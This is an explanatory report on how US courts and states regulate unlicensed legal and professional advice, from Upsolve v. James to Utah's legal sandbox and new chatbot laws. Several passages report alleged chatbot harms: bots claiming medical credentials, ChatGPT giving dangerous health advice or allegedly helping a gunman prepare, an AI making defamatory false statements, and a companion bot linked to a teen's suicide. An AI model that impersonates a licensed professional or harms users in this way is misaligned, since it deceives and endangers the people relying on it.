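The most direct test of whether free-speech law protects unlicensed legal advice comes from New York, where suits over unpaid debts make up about a quarter of the cases filed in state court. Defendants fail to respond in 70% to 90% of these suits, so creditors usually win by default without proving anything. They may then take the defendant's wages or seize a bank account. Many of the claims are plainly without merit, according to the plaintiffs in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

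New York offers a one-page form on which defendants tick their defences. One box is for "laches", a rule against claims that a creditor has unreasonably delayed bringing. Upsolve, a nonprofit, thought many people would need help with such terms and planned to train volunteers called Justice Advocates. A volunteer would:

1. check whether the programme suited the client
2. explain the limits of the help
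3. advise whether to answer the suit
4. advise how to complete the form, using the client's answers to a set of simple questions
5. explain where and how to file it

Outside experts reviewed the training guide. Volunteers had to promise to work for free, stay within the guide, keep clients' information confidential and follow lawyers' rules on conflicts of interest. One prospective volunteer, the Reverend John Udo-Okon, was a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners often asked him for legal help. He collected 114 signatures from people who wanted his free legal advice.

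Everyone agreed that the plan would break New York's rules against unauthorised practice of law, because the volunteers would give personal advice without a law licence or a lawyer's supervision. Upsolve and Udo-Okon sued Letitia James, the state's attorney general, before starting. In 2022 Judge Paul Crotty issued a preliminary injunction, which temporarily stopped her from enforcing the rules against them. He considered the rules content based and thought they would probably fail strict scrutiny.

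The Second Circuit cancelled the injunction in September 2025, but it agreed with Upsolve that the rules restricted speech. James had argued that they regulated the mental work of applying law to a client's facts, which comes before any words. The court replied that nobody would prosecute a volunteer who worked out advice but never shared it. It did not decide whether drafting court papers or appearing before a judge would also count as speech. Upsolve's volunteers would do neither, but ChatGPT allegedly drafted dozens of filings for Graciela Dela Torre.

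The court then held that the rules were content neutral. They applied to advice for both creditors and debtors, did not favour any legal position, and left people free to discuss the law in public. In the court's view, the rules depended on the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of the speech, not on its message. The court had used the same reasoning in *Brokamp v. James* (2023) to uphold New York's licence requirement for mental-health counsellors.

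Judge Lewis Kaplan, who had taken over the case, applied intermediate scrutiny and dismissed the suit in March 2026 without hearing evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints much of his opinion. He found that education, exams and character checks protect people from incompetent or dishonest advisers. He called Upsolve's promise of reliable advice "beside the point" because the law had to be justified for advisers in general, not for each programme. He added that anyone could still get a licence, and that Upsolve could publish its whole training guide, including its advice on when to raise each defence.

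Under this ruling, a volunteer may not read the guide with a debtor and point to the box it recommends, although the debtor may read it alone and tick that box. Kaplan justified the difference by saying that people are most likely to rely on personal advice. That is plausible, but he did not require the state to show that trained, unpaid volunteers had harmed anyone. The injunction had protected the programme for more than three years, and the results of any advice volunteers gave in that time would have been useful evidence. A chatbot developer in New York would face the same obstacle, and even excellent data on the chatbot's accuracy might not earn the developer an exemption.

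Upsolve argued in its *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026) that Kaplan's approach conflicts with *Hines* and *Richwine*, in which courts expected the government to produce evidence. It also said that the dismissal appeared to have made its request for review of the 2025 decision moot, and suggested that the Supreme Court vacate that decision. The Court declined to hear the case on 30 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). It decided *Chiles* the next day.

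Upsolve has appealed again, and the Cato Institute (2026) and the Manhattan Institute filed briefs supporting it in June. Upsolve's lawyers now argue that *Chiles* undermines *Brokamp*. They have a point that the rule depends on content, because an official has to know what a volunteer said to decide whether it was illegal. A volunteer may tell a client how to budget, for example, but not that the creditor sued too late. But New York has no obvious interest in suppressing the idea that a debt is too old to collect. The rule is probably best understood as content based but viewpoint neutral, a kind of law that Kagan left for a later case.

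### Is a chatbot's answer anyone's speech?

Nobody doubted that Upsolve's volunteers, as people, could claim freedom of speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech at all. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

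Other cases are testing the question. One plaintiff lost her husband in a shooting at Florida State University and says ChatGPT helped the gunman prepare for it. She argues in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In July 2026, Google failed to win dismissal of activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over its AI's false statements (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). That ruling allows the case to proceed but does not establish that the statements were Google's own speech.

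The developer is the most obvious candidate for the speaker, since it trains the model and decides how it should respond. But no employee writes or approves a particular reply to a tenant, and the developer may not agree with it. OpenAI has also made it harder to claim that it is the speaker by describing ChatGPT, in the Nippon case, as a system that predicts words. The user has a better claim to be the speaker when she asks for a document, adopts it and files it in her own name, but advice that tells her something she didn't know is much harder to describe as her own speech.

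The best argument for protection relies on the user's right to receive information. In 1976 the Supreme Court let consumers challenge Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, although the ban applied to pharmacists. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without asking whether the foreign senders had any constitutional rights. A tenant could argue that a state may not keep her from reading an explanation of her eviction notice merely because software wrote it. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output should be protected as speech because the alternative is to let the government decide what answers AI may give. This is a serious concern for legal advice, since the government is often the user's opponent.

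Critics can respond that an AI company is selling a product and should answer for the harm that product does. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, calls for courts to hold the companies accountable. Jackson's point about competence also applies, because a tenant who asks for her filing deadline wants the right date, and a wrong one contributes nothing to public debate.

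A right to receive advice would also offer only limited protection. The people who signed Udo-Okon's petition wanted to hear from him, but that did not save Upsolve's programme. Even if listeners' rights gave a chatbot the same protection as a human adviser, New York could still restrict it under the *Upsolve* decisions.

A developer has one argument that Upsolve lacked. Kaplan described New York's rules as a restriction, not a prohibition, because anyone willing to meet the requirements could get a licence. Software cannot attend law school or pass a character review, so for a chatbot the same rules amount to a ban. A state could reply that it has even more reason to keep out an adviser it cannot discipline, but that reply would be less convincing if the state had refused to create any way for a company to show that its product was safe and accept responsibility for it.

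If courts treat chatbot answers as speech, the form of a rule will matter a lot. The estimates below are based on the decisions so far.

| Rule for a legal chatbot | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| It may not falsely claim to be a lawyer to attract customers | Probably lawful, because fraud has long had little protection |
| It must disclose that it is not a lawyer | Probably lawful if the notice is factual and uncontroversial |
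| Its developer must compensate users for proven injuries from negligent advice | More secure than a ban, because *Chiles* looked favourably on suits that require proof of injury |
| It may not give personal legal advice | Intermediate scrutiny in New York's federal courts, and unsettled elsewhere |
| It may advise tenants to move out but not to contest an eviction | Almost certainly unlawful, because it favours one viewpoint |

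NetChoice, a technology industry group, calls *Chiles* "a direct warning" to states drafting AI laws. A New York bill on chatbots that give professional advice is one that could be challenged.

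## What rules are states writing for chatbots that give professional advice?

The disputes over ChatGPT, LegalZoom and Upsolve all turned on rules written for people or for general purposes. Some state legislatures and regulators are now writing rules for AI products specifically. The rules differ mainly in what triggers them:

- **A title:** the chatbot claims or implies that a licensed professional is giving the advice.
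- **A function:** the product offers a service, such as therapy, that the state reserves for licensed people.
- **The substance of a reply:** the chatbot gives advice that would be unlicensed practice if it came from a human.
- **Missing safeguards:** the regulator promises to leave a product alone, but only if its provider meets certain conditions.

### Claiming a licence

California already barred unlicensed people from using titles such as "doctor" to suggest that they held a health care licence. AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any term or phrase in an AI system's "advertising or functionality" that "indicates or implies" that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the state's health licensing boards can enforce the law.

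Because of the word "functionality", the rule covers the chatbot's replies to users as well as its advertising. A company can check an advertisement before publishing it, but its model may generate a reply claiming to be a nurse that nobody at the company wrote. Developers therefore have to train their models not to make such claims and test that they don't.

Role-play is the hard case for these rules. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI over bots that claimed medical credentials. The company lets people chat with invented characters and tells them to treat the replies as fiction. Someone acting out a hospital drama is not deceived when a character calls itself a surgeon. But a user with real symptoms who asks a "psychiatrist" character whether it is licensed wants a true answer, and may believe the reply despite the general notice about fiction. Whether the user was sincerely asking for help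 seems a better test than whether the character has a medical title, although a company would often have to guess.

Like Alaska's rule for legal advisers, title rules don't address bad advice from a chatbot that is accurately labeled. Such a chatbot could tell a Californian to stop taking her heart medication without violating AB 489. The law also covers only health care, so California would have to use other laws against a chatbot presented as a lawyer.

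### Offering therapy

Illinois and Nevada passed stricter laws in 2025. Illinois's HB 1806 bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. Nevada's AB 406 bars companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. It also bars them from representing that their systems can provide such care, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation.

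Although the Illinois and Nevada laws both regulate what a product does, a company's legal exposure depends heavily on how it designs and describes that product. Illinois exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and a general chatbot can comfort an anxious user every night without claiming to provide therapy. Nevada's law has a similar gap because its test is whether a system was specifically programmed to act as a therapist, which ChatGPT was not.

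In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, an AI therapy app, saw a message complaining that the state's new law banned apps like it while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. Ash's maker has an obvious interest in that argument, but the law's text partly supports it. People who can't use Ash can still use ChatGPT, and the law doesn't require anyone to compare their safety.

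Illinois also limits how licensed therapists may use AI. They can use it for scheduling and notes, and for drafting treatment plans that they then review and approve. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even if they review every transcript afterward. That distinction makes sense if the danger lies in the conversation itself, because a therapist can check a treatment plan before using it, but might read a transcript too late to help a suicidal client.

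The law firm Dechert groups the Illinois and Nevada laws with Tennessee's SB 1580 and contrasts all three with a New York bill that covers many professions.

### New York's S7263

As introduced in April 2025, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have barred a chatbot's "proprietor" from letting it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The ban would have applied whatever the chatbot called itself, and it covered law and many other professions, including medicine and architecture.

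A proprietor was any person, company or government body that "owns, operates or deploys" a chatbot, but not a developer that licensed the technology to someone else. If a tenants' charity used a model licensed from OpenAI to build a chatbot for people facing eviction, the charity would be liable, not OpenAI. OpenAI would be the proprietor of ChatGPT because it runs ChatGPT itself. Anyone harmed could sue for actual damages, and also recover legal costs if the violation was wilful. Telling users they were talking to a machine would not remove liability.

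#### Supporters' reasons

The sponsors of a New York chatbot bill wanted professional advice to come only from licensed humans, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*. Their memo cited warnings from the American Psychological Association about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists. The association feared that bots programmed to reinforce a user's thinking, rather than challenge it, could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. That is a good reason to regulate therapy bots, but it hardly applies to chatbots that answer questions about land surveying.

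A New York State Bar Association committee backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), arguing that detailed advice from chatbots can mislead the public and that their proprietors should pay for the resulting harm. But it had "significant concerns" about covering so many professions together, which could make the law hard to enforce and discourage legitimate uses of AI. It urged legislators to regulate one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and cited Illinois and Nevada as examples.

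#### Critics' objections

Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, criticized the bill in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). The bill's title used the word "impersonating", but a company could be liable without any false claim. He predicted that companies would disable anything resembling legal help, which would hurt people without lawyers most and protect lawyers from some competition. The bill also made no exception for tools that lawyers use in their own work.

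The bill asked whether a chatbot's reply would be illegal if a human gave it. That part is easier to defend, though Roberts thought it unworkable. It would have blocked the argument, which OpenAI is making in Illinois, that licensing laws do not apply to software because software is not a "person". It would also have left general statements about the law outside the ban, because humans can legally make them. But the bill would have carried all the uncertainty of New York's existing rules into a law that any unhappy user could sue under.

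His question about the word "permit" is more serious, because the bill did not specify whether a chatbot's proprietor was liable for every harmful reply or only for those it could reasonably have prevented. On a strict reading, the proprietor would have had to pay even after taking every sensible precaution, a harsher standard than the one for licensed professionals. A lawyer who gives wrong advice, for example, is generally liable for malpractice only if she was careless.

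Two New York tools for tenants faced "potential shutdown" under the New York proposal, according to the *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026) of the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform. Roxanne helps tenants whose homes need repairs, and Depositron helps them recover security deposits. Sateesh Nori, whose organisation developed both, spoke to the committee about them in May 2026.

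#### The amended bill

Eleven days later the New York State Senate replaced the core of the bill, bringing it much closer to the narrow law against false claims that Roberts had recommended.

| | Original, April 2025 | Amended, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What is forbidden** | A substantive reply that would be unlicensed practice from a human | Impersonating a real or fictitious practitioner in a way that would be illegal for a human |
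| **Who is responsible** | The proprietor, including government bodies | The "operator", a similar definition that no longer mentions government bodies |
| **State of mind** | Not specified | The operator must "knowingly permit" it |
| **Who can sue** | Anyone harmed | The attorney general |
| **Consequences** | Actual damages, plus legal costs if wilful | Court orders and up to $15,000 a day |
| **User defeats the safeguards on purpose** | Not addressed | Operator not liable |
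| **Telling users the chatbot is not human** | Does not remove liability | Does not remove liability |

The Assembly narrowed its matching bill in stages. One draft, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), already banned impersonation but had no knowledge requirement and no exception for operators whose users had tricked the chatbot. The Assembly added both in the next version, which has the same operative text as the Senate's bill.

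The amended bill does not define "impersonate". The word ordinarily means pretending to be someone, so on that reading a chatbot that chose a tenant's defence without claiming to be a lawyer would not violate the bill. A prosecutor might argue that doing a lawyer's work counts as impersonating one, since the bill also refers to the laws on unlicensed practice. The narrower reading seems better because legislators deleted the words about substantive advice.

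The disclosure rule is also limited to notices that the chatbot is not human, which are different from notices that it is not a lawyer. Under the narrow reading, a prominent statement that no lawyer is involved would be good evidence that nobody was impersonating one. Admitting that it was software would not help a chatbot that introduced itself as a "licensed AI attorney."

Legislators did not take all the bar committee's advice. The amended bill still covers the same range of professions and still requires the notice about AI to be at least as large as the largest text on the website, a requirement the committee had called impracticable and possibly at odds with accessibility standards.

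LegiScan's *Imposes liability for damages caused by a chatbot impersonating certain licensed professionals* shows that the Assembly bill was ready for a final vote on 1 June 2026, but the Senate sent its version back to the Rules Committee on 5 June. LegiScan had listed no further action by early September. The bill had gone to the same committee in June 2025 and started again the following January. The two-year session ends in December 2026, so the bill must be reintroduced if it has not passed by then.

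New York did enact a chatbot law that autumn, but it depends on the user's age, not the type of advice. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behaviour by companion chatbots towards users under 18. The attorney general can sue for damages, have a chatbot shut down or have data destroyed.

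### Colorado's promise not to prosecute

Colorado has left its definition of legal practice alone and changed how it enforces it. In September 2025 the Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which handles unauthorized practice cases for the state's supreme court, adopted a policy of generally not pursuing certain legal-help tools. IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety*, from a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, lists the conditions:

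- A lawyer supervises the service or oversees its quality.
- The provider makes clear that it is not a licensed lawyer.
- It explains how it handles private and confidential information.
- Users acknowledge what the service is and what its limits are.
- There is no evidence that the provider has misled or harmed consumers.

According to committee minutes from Utah, a provider must also take reasonable steps to minimise errors and must not act as the user's representative. The policy excludes matters involving imprisonment, juvenile detention, safety, or custodial decisions. It runs for three years, and the office plans to evaluate it afterwards.

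In ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*, Jessica Yates, who heads the office, said she had in mind people who represent themselves in disputes with, for example, a landlord or an insurance company. The tenant with an eviction notice and Graciela Dela Torre, whose ChatGPT filings led Nippon to sue OpenAI, both fit that description. But ChatGPT might not qualify unless OpenAI had lawyers overseeing the quality of its legal answers.

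Colorado is unusual in accepting that useful help often has to fit the user's case. Its policy refers to legal information "tailored to someone's circumstances", which many courts would call advice. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* (Bednarz, Byram and colleagues, 2026), a guide for regulators elsewhere, offers some evidence for this approach. The Los Angeles Superior Court's traffic ticket tool originally explained tickets in general terms. Use more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up the driver's ticket and show the options for that case. A family law chatbot without access to case facts was not accurate enough to deploy, at only 60%. The comparison is suggestive at best, because higher use does not show that a tool is more accurate, and traffic tickets are simpler than divorces.

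#### What the promise is worth

The policy only describes how one office plans to use its discretion, and it "does not have the force of law". Bednarz and colleagues explain that a provider cannot use such a policy as a defence if a customer sues. The office can withdraw it at any time, and it does not bind future regulators or other enforcers. Not binding other enforcers matters less in Colorado, which enforces its unauthorized practice rules only through civil cases. New York treats some violations as felonies, so a similar promise there would also need the support of criminal prosecutors.

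Bednarz and colleagues concede that some companies will stay out of a state that offers nothing firmer than a policy. They still see value in one because a regulator can issue it quickly, without waiting years for a new rule, and can revise it as the technology changes. A more cautious regulator could make the same kind of promise about a single product in a "no-action letter". But if every state wrote its own conditions, developers would face another patchwork on top of the existing one.

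The biggest flaw in Colorado's policy is probably the lack of data. Any provider that meets the conditions is covered automatically, without applying or reporting anything. This keeps the policy cheap to run, but Colorado may reach the end of its three years knowing little about how users fared. Complaints will reveal some failures, but a tenant won't complain that a tool never mentioned a valid defence if she doesn't know she had one.

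### Exemptions in exchange for a disclosure

Other reformers want stronger legal protection with fewer conditions, modelled on the Texas law that ended the case against Quicken Family Lawyer by exempting software that says it is no substitute for an attorney. LegalFix's *Section 81.101. Definition* shows that the exemption also covers products distributed through websites. According to the Utah committee's minutes, a draft report from the New York City Bar proposes a similar safe harbour for AI legal tools. At an earlier meeting, the committee listed California under "disclosure-based authorizations" in a comparison of state approaches published by Utah Courts.

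Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer who sits on the City Bar's AI task force, has promoted the Texas approach nationally. He suggests also requiring providers to warn users that what they type is not confidential and that no attorney-client relationship exists. Pera told the ABA Journal that AI does not practise law, because anyone, or anything, may dispense legal information. But many chatbot replies apply the law to one person's facts, which makes them advice rather than information. The better argument for an exemption is that some of this advice helps people.

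The Tennessee Supreme Court has been reviewing how it regulates lawyers. It did not ask about AI, but a group of Tennessee lawyers raised the subject in April 2026 in *Proposal Regarding Artificial Intelligence, Unauthorized Practice of Law*. They argued that the central problem is uncertainty about the rules, "not the prohibition itself". They said this uncertainty deters legal aid groups and careful developers, and leaves the public with general chatbots not designed for legal help.

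Uncertainty probably does have that effect, but a clear ban would also end the uncertainty, and these lawyers would be unlikely to welcome one. They want the tools permitted, so they also need to show that the tools help people. Bednarz and colleagues, who favour reform, acknowledge that evidence about outcomes for consumers "remains limited".

A disclosure rule gives developers more certainty than Colorado's policy because it changes the law itself. But it protects users less, because Colorado requires someone qualified to oversee the product. A disclosure notice only informs a tenant that she lacks the loyalty, confidentiality and insurance a lawyer would provide, and she may have no realistic alternative to clicking "I understand".

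### Suing over harm without a licensing rule

People who have followed harmful advice can sometimes sue without having to show that giving it required a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a case in a California state court. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries.

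In an ordinary negligence suit, the court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care and whether he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice. Those questions are much more closely tied to harm than the question of whether ChatGPT practised medicine. A negligence standard also wouldn't penalize correct advice, however personal.

People can bring such suits only after they have been harmed. American negligence law compensates physical injury more readily than purely financial loss, so a patient with an embolism can win damages more easily than a tenant who lost a $1,500 deposit. Few lawyers would take the tenant's case anyway, because it would cost more to bring than she could win. Many AI products also come with broad liability waivers. Pera told the Utah committee that some of these waivers may violate consumer protection laws, and North Carolina already bans them for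 websites that generate legal documents.

State attorneys general can act where individual claims are too small or too hard to prove. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Levy reports that they accuse it of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the complaints also allege dangerous medical advice. The states can show that a company misled people about a chatbot's safety without proving that the chatbot practised medicine. As in the federal case against DoNotPay, though, a company that promises less is harder to sue.

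### One request under four kinds of rule

Suppose a tenant asks a general chatbot, "I've been served with eviction papers and I keep having panic attacks. How do I cope, and what do I put in my answer?" Over the next few evenings, the chatbot talks her through her fears and teaches her exercises to manage the attacks. It also tells her that her notice was too short and fills in the court form. It never claims to be anything but software. The table gives the likely result under each rule, leaving aside each state's older licensing laws.

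| Rule | Help with panic attacks | Help with the eviction answer |
|---|---|---|
| **California, AB 489** | Allowed, because nothing implies that a licensed person is involved | Not covered |
| **Illinois, HB 1806** | Doubtful: general self-help material is exempt, but a course of treatment is not | Not covered |
| **New York, original S7263** | Liable for resulting losses if a human would have needed a licence | Liable for resulting losses, since choosing a defence and completing the form would probably be legal practice |
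| **New York, amended S7263** | Probably allowed, because the chatbot does not pose as a therapist | Probably allowed, because it does not pose as a lawyer |
| **Colorado's policy** | Not covered | Tolerated if a lawyer oversees the service and the provider meets the other conditions |

Small changes in the facts would change these results. If the product were an app marketed for therapy, its help with panic attacks would be much harder to defend in Illinois and probably illegal in Nevada. If the tenant added that her landlord had threatened to hurt her, Colorado's policy might no longer protect the provider, because the matter would involve safety.

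A developer that wanted to use one reply in every state would have to drop most of the useful parts. The reply could explain panic attacks and eviction answers in general terms, and suggest a therapist and a lawyer. Tenants in Colorado would then get less help than their regulator is willing to allow. Adjusting the reply to the user's location would avoid this, but the developer would need to identify the user's state and keep up with its rules.

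The rules also differ if the chatbot gets her filing deadline wrong and she is evicted. AB 489 and HB 1806 would not apply. New York's original bill would have let her sue for what she lost, but under the amended version only the attorney general could act, and giving a wrong date is not impersonation. Colorado's regulator could decide that the provider had harmed a consumer and no longer deserved protection, but the policy offers her no compensation. In most of these states she would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, for which she would probably need a lawyer.

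## How does a legal services sandbox decide which services to allow?

Colorado takes no action against a legal tool if its provider meets certain conditions, and the provider does not have to apply or report anything. In Utah's sandbox, which the state's supreme court opened in August 2020, a company or charity must get the court's permission before it starts and then report on every service it delivers.

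### From "is this legal practice?" to "how likely is harm?"

In the sandbox, an unlicensed provider can get permission to practice law if the service is unlikely to cause too much harm. Outside it, the test is whether a service counts as legal practice. Utah's definition, reprinted in the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) papers, covers advising people or drafting documents for them by applying the law to their "facts and circumstances".

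Standing Order No. 15 created Utah's sandbox, which the Innovation Office runs. In the amended version, the Utah Supreme Court (2022) requires the office to compare a service's risks with the help people can get now, not with "an ideal of perfect legal representation by a lawyer". The court noted that many people get no help at all. The office must also set thresholds for acceptable harm, considering how likely and how serious the harm would be. It generally acts when the evidence of harm exceeds the threshold. The court accepted that some people might be harmed without any enforcement action following, and said they could still sue.

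A service can look safe or unsafe depending on what it is compared with. Suppose creditors sue 100 people who have good defences, and 70 of them would never respond, which is the low end of the range in New York. A chatbot gets 90 of the 100 to file an answer, but makes a serious mistake in nine of those answers. It does worse than a perfect lawyer, who would have spoiled none of those nine cases, but it produces 81 sound answers where there would otherwise have been at most 30. The order doesn't specify how many spoiled cases would be too many.

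The Innovation Office watches for three harms:

- A consumer gets an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result.
- A consumer fails to exercise legal rights through ignorance or bad advice.
- A consumer buys an unnecessary or inappropriate legal service.

Utah adapted its method from a 2019 proposal by IAALS, which now also evaluates the sandbox. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) compares Utah's list of harms with the proposal's, which also included paying too much for a service and not seeking legal services at all. Utah had some reason to omit the second, since no provider causes it, but it is the harm that a ban on unlicensed help is most likely to cause. A regulator that investigates only providers will never receive a complaint about it.

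### Innovation levels

The office gives each service an innovation level, a rating of how far the service departs from lawyers' ordinary work. In practice, the rating depends on how much a lawyer is involved.

| Level | Who delivers the service | What a software company might offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Licensed lawyers, but nonlawyers own part of the firm, employ or manage the lawyers, or share their fees | A website that matches people in debt with lawyers |
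| **Moderate** | Nonlawyers or software, with a Utah lawyer overseeing the service's development and continuing to check its quality | A chatbot whose replies a lawyer regularly reviews |
| **High** | Nonlawyers or software, with little or no continuing involvement by a Utah lawyer | A chatbot that works without a lawyer checking it |

Many low-innovation providers are alternative business structures (ABSs), law firms that nonlawyers may partly or wholly own. At the moderate level, a lawyer can oversee a service's development, for example by writing templates and checklists, instead of approving each reply. The lawyer must then direct regular reviews of the service's accuracy.

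The office originally used four "risk" levels. Cornett and colleagues explain that it switched to "innovation" because "risk" sounded negative. The original lowest level included software that completed legal documents with a lawyer's involvement, but the sandbox no longer covers that service. The court wrote in 2024 that providers offering only legal information or scrivener services were probably not practising law and did not need its permission. The distinction between information and advice therefore still determines who has to apply.

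The court also based the levels on an assumption about harm rather than evidence of it. It presumes that Utah-licensed lawyers are competent and treats less involvement by lawyers as more risk. Yet trained nonlawyers did as well as lawyers in several of the studies Engstrom and Knowlton reviewed. The levels also don't reflect what is at stake, so software that handles name changes gets the same rating as software that handles evictions if a lawyer plays the same part in both. They are more useful for deciding how closely to watch a new service than for predicting how it will perform.

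### Getting permission

Cornett and colleagues describe an application process with several stages:

1. The provider describes its owners, the service and the rules it wants the court to waive, and assesses the risks to consumers itself. It pays $250 and consents to background and credit checks on the people who control or finance it.
2. The Innovation Office checks that the application is complete and asks for anything missing.
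3. A committee made up of volunteers discusses the application at a monthly public meeting and votes on whether to recommend it.
4. The supreme court decides, and can approve all, part or none of the proposal. As of June 2024, it had never rejected a provider that the committee recommended.

Low- and moderate-innovation providers can normally start work once the court approves them. A high-innovation provider gets only provisional authorisation. It must name the specific service it will offer, such as responding to an eviction notice, and cannot serve anyone until two independent lawyers have assessed that service.

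Since 2023, the people who control or finance a provider have also had to accept duties much like a lawyer's. They must act in clients' interests, avoid harmful conflicts, keep clients' information confidential and not interfere with lawyers' professional judgment. If they breach these duties, the court can end the provider's authorisation and ban them from applying again. The duties give clients some of the protection that comes with a lawyer's licence, even when software gives the advice.

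Providers must also tell clients what kind of business they are. For example, in its *Utah Consumer Disclosure & Regulatory Status*, Superlegal tells users of its contract-review service that it is "not a traditional law firm" and links to the court's order.

### Watching for harm after launch

Moderate- and high-innovation providers report monthly, and low-innovation providers report quarterly. For each service, they record what the client asked for, what the client received, the price, the legal outcome and any complaint. The Utah Supreme Court told the state bar in March 2023 that it looks for warning signs such as poor outcomes, disproportionate costs, or a mismatch between what clients wanted and what they got.

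That year the court also started requiring a short survey of every client, because some critics thought posting a complaint link was too passive. Clients report how likely they are to recommend the service and how it helped them. Their ratings may reveal rudeness or delay, but a client who never learns that she had a good defence may still be satisfied.

A lawyer reading the file could notice the missing defence. High-innovation providers must be audited once they have closed 20 to 30 cases, and the court can order an audit of a moderate-innovation provider. The provider gathers 20 files and removes the clients' identities, and the Innovation Office removes the provider's identity. Two Utah lawyers with relevant expertise then review the files independently. In 2024 the court called audits of these providers the most valuable source of information about harm to consumers.

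Twenty files are a small sample for software that might serve thousands of people. If a chatbot made a serious mistake in 5% of cases, 20 randomly chosen files would contain no such mistake about 36% of the time. At an error rate of 1%, they would contain none about 82% of the time. An audit of this size can catch a service that fails often, but it cannot show that serious errors are rare. The company might also change the chatbot's model after the audit.

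When the office receives a complaint or suspicious data, it moves the provider from "green" to "blue" status while it considers whether one of the three harms is probable. If it is, the office asks the provider for an explanation. A provider that cannot dispel the concern moves to "yellow" and gets a chance to fix the problem while the office investigates further. If the office confirms the harm, it recommends a response to the committee, such as suspension ("orange") or termination ("red"). Poor reporting can have the same consequences, and data more than two weeks late can lead to suspension.

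After a year in Utah's sandbox, a provider with a satisfactory record can get an annual licence, which lets it report only every six months. The licence cannot outlast the pilot, and Utah has not created a way for providers to leave the sandbox with permanent permission to practise.

### A chatbot for debt cases

Suppose a Utah company builds a chatbot for people whose creditors have sued them. A user uploads the court papers, and the chatbot asks when she received them, checks whether the creditor sued too late, and drafts her answer to the lawsuit. Providing this service is legal practice under Utah's definition, so the company needs permission. It would not need permission for a chatbot that only explained how debt cases work.

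The Innovation Office would look for each of the three harms. The chatbot might give the user a deadline later than the real one, so that she loses by default. It might overlook a defence she was entitled to raise. Or it might charge her for an answer that doesn't help her, because she clearly owes the money and needs a payment plan.

The conditions would depend on whether the company kept a lawyer involved.

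| | A Utah lawyer oversees development and regularly checks quality | No lawyer has a continuing role |
|---|---|---|
| **Innovation level** | Moderate | High |
| **Before launch** | The court's authorisation | The court's authorisation, plus an assessment by two independent lawyers |
| **Assessment fee before launch** | None | $1,000 for each legal area |
| **Reports** | Monthly | Monthly |
| **Audit of 20 files** | If the court requires one | Required after 20 to 30 closed cases |
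| **Cases needed for an annual licence** | 100 | 150 |

Either version would have to survey its users and tell them how to complain. If the company later wanted to advise people on bankruptcy, it would need further permission.

Because Utah's sandbox looks at the risk of harm, features that caused legal trouble elsewhere can count in a chatbot's favour. Asking users when their papers arrived would have broken the rule in *Brumbaugh*, but it makes a wrong deadline less likely, so it should help the company's application in Utah. Involving a lawyer also lowers the service's innovation level in the sandbox, whereas in Missouri the use of human proofreaders counted against LegalZoom.

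A general chatbot such as ChatGPT would probably not qualify. Since 2024, Utah has required a provider's effect on Utah consumers to be substantial relative to its overall reach, and the state accounts for a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The rule makes sense for a regulator with a small staff, but it excludes the kind of product that people without lawyers are most likely to be using.

### Why Utah narrowed the sandbox

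By March 2023 the court had authorised 49 providers. State bar leaders wanted the sandbox limited to businesses that were improving access to justice in Utah. The court partly agreed and began requiring new applicants to show that they would reach people the market underserved, for example by cutting prices or using software to make help easier to get. Investors who only wanted to pay for more advertising of existing legal services would not qualify. The court paused new applications while it made the changes.

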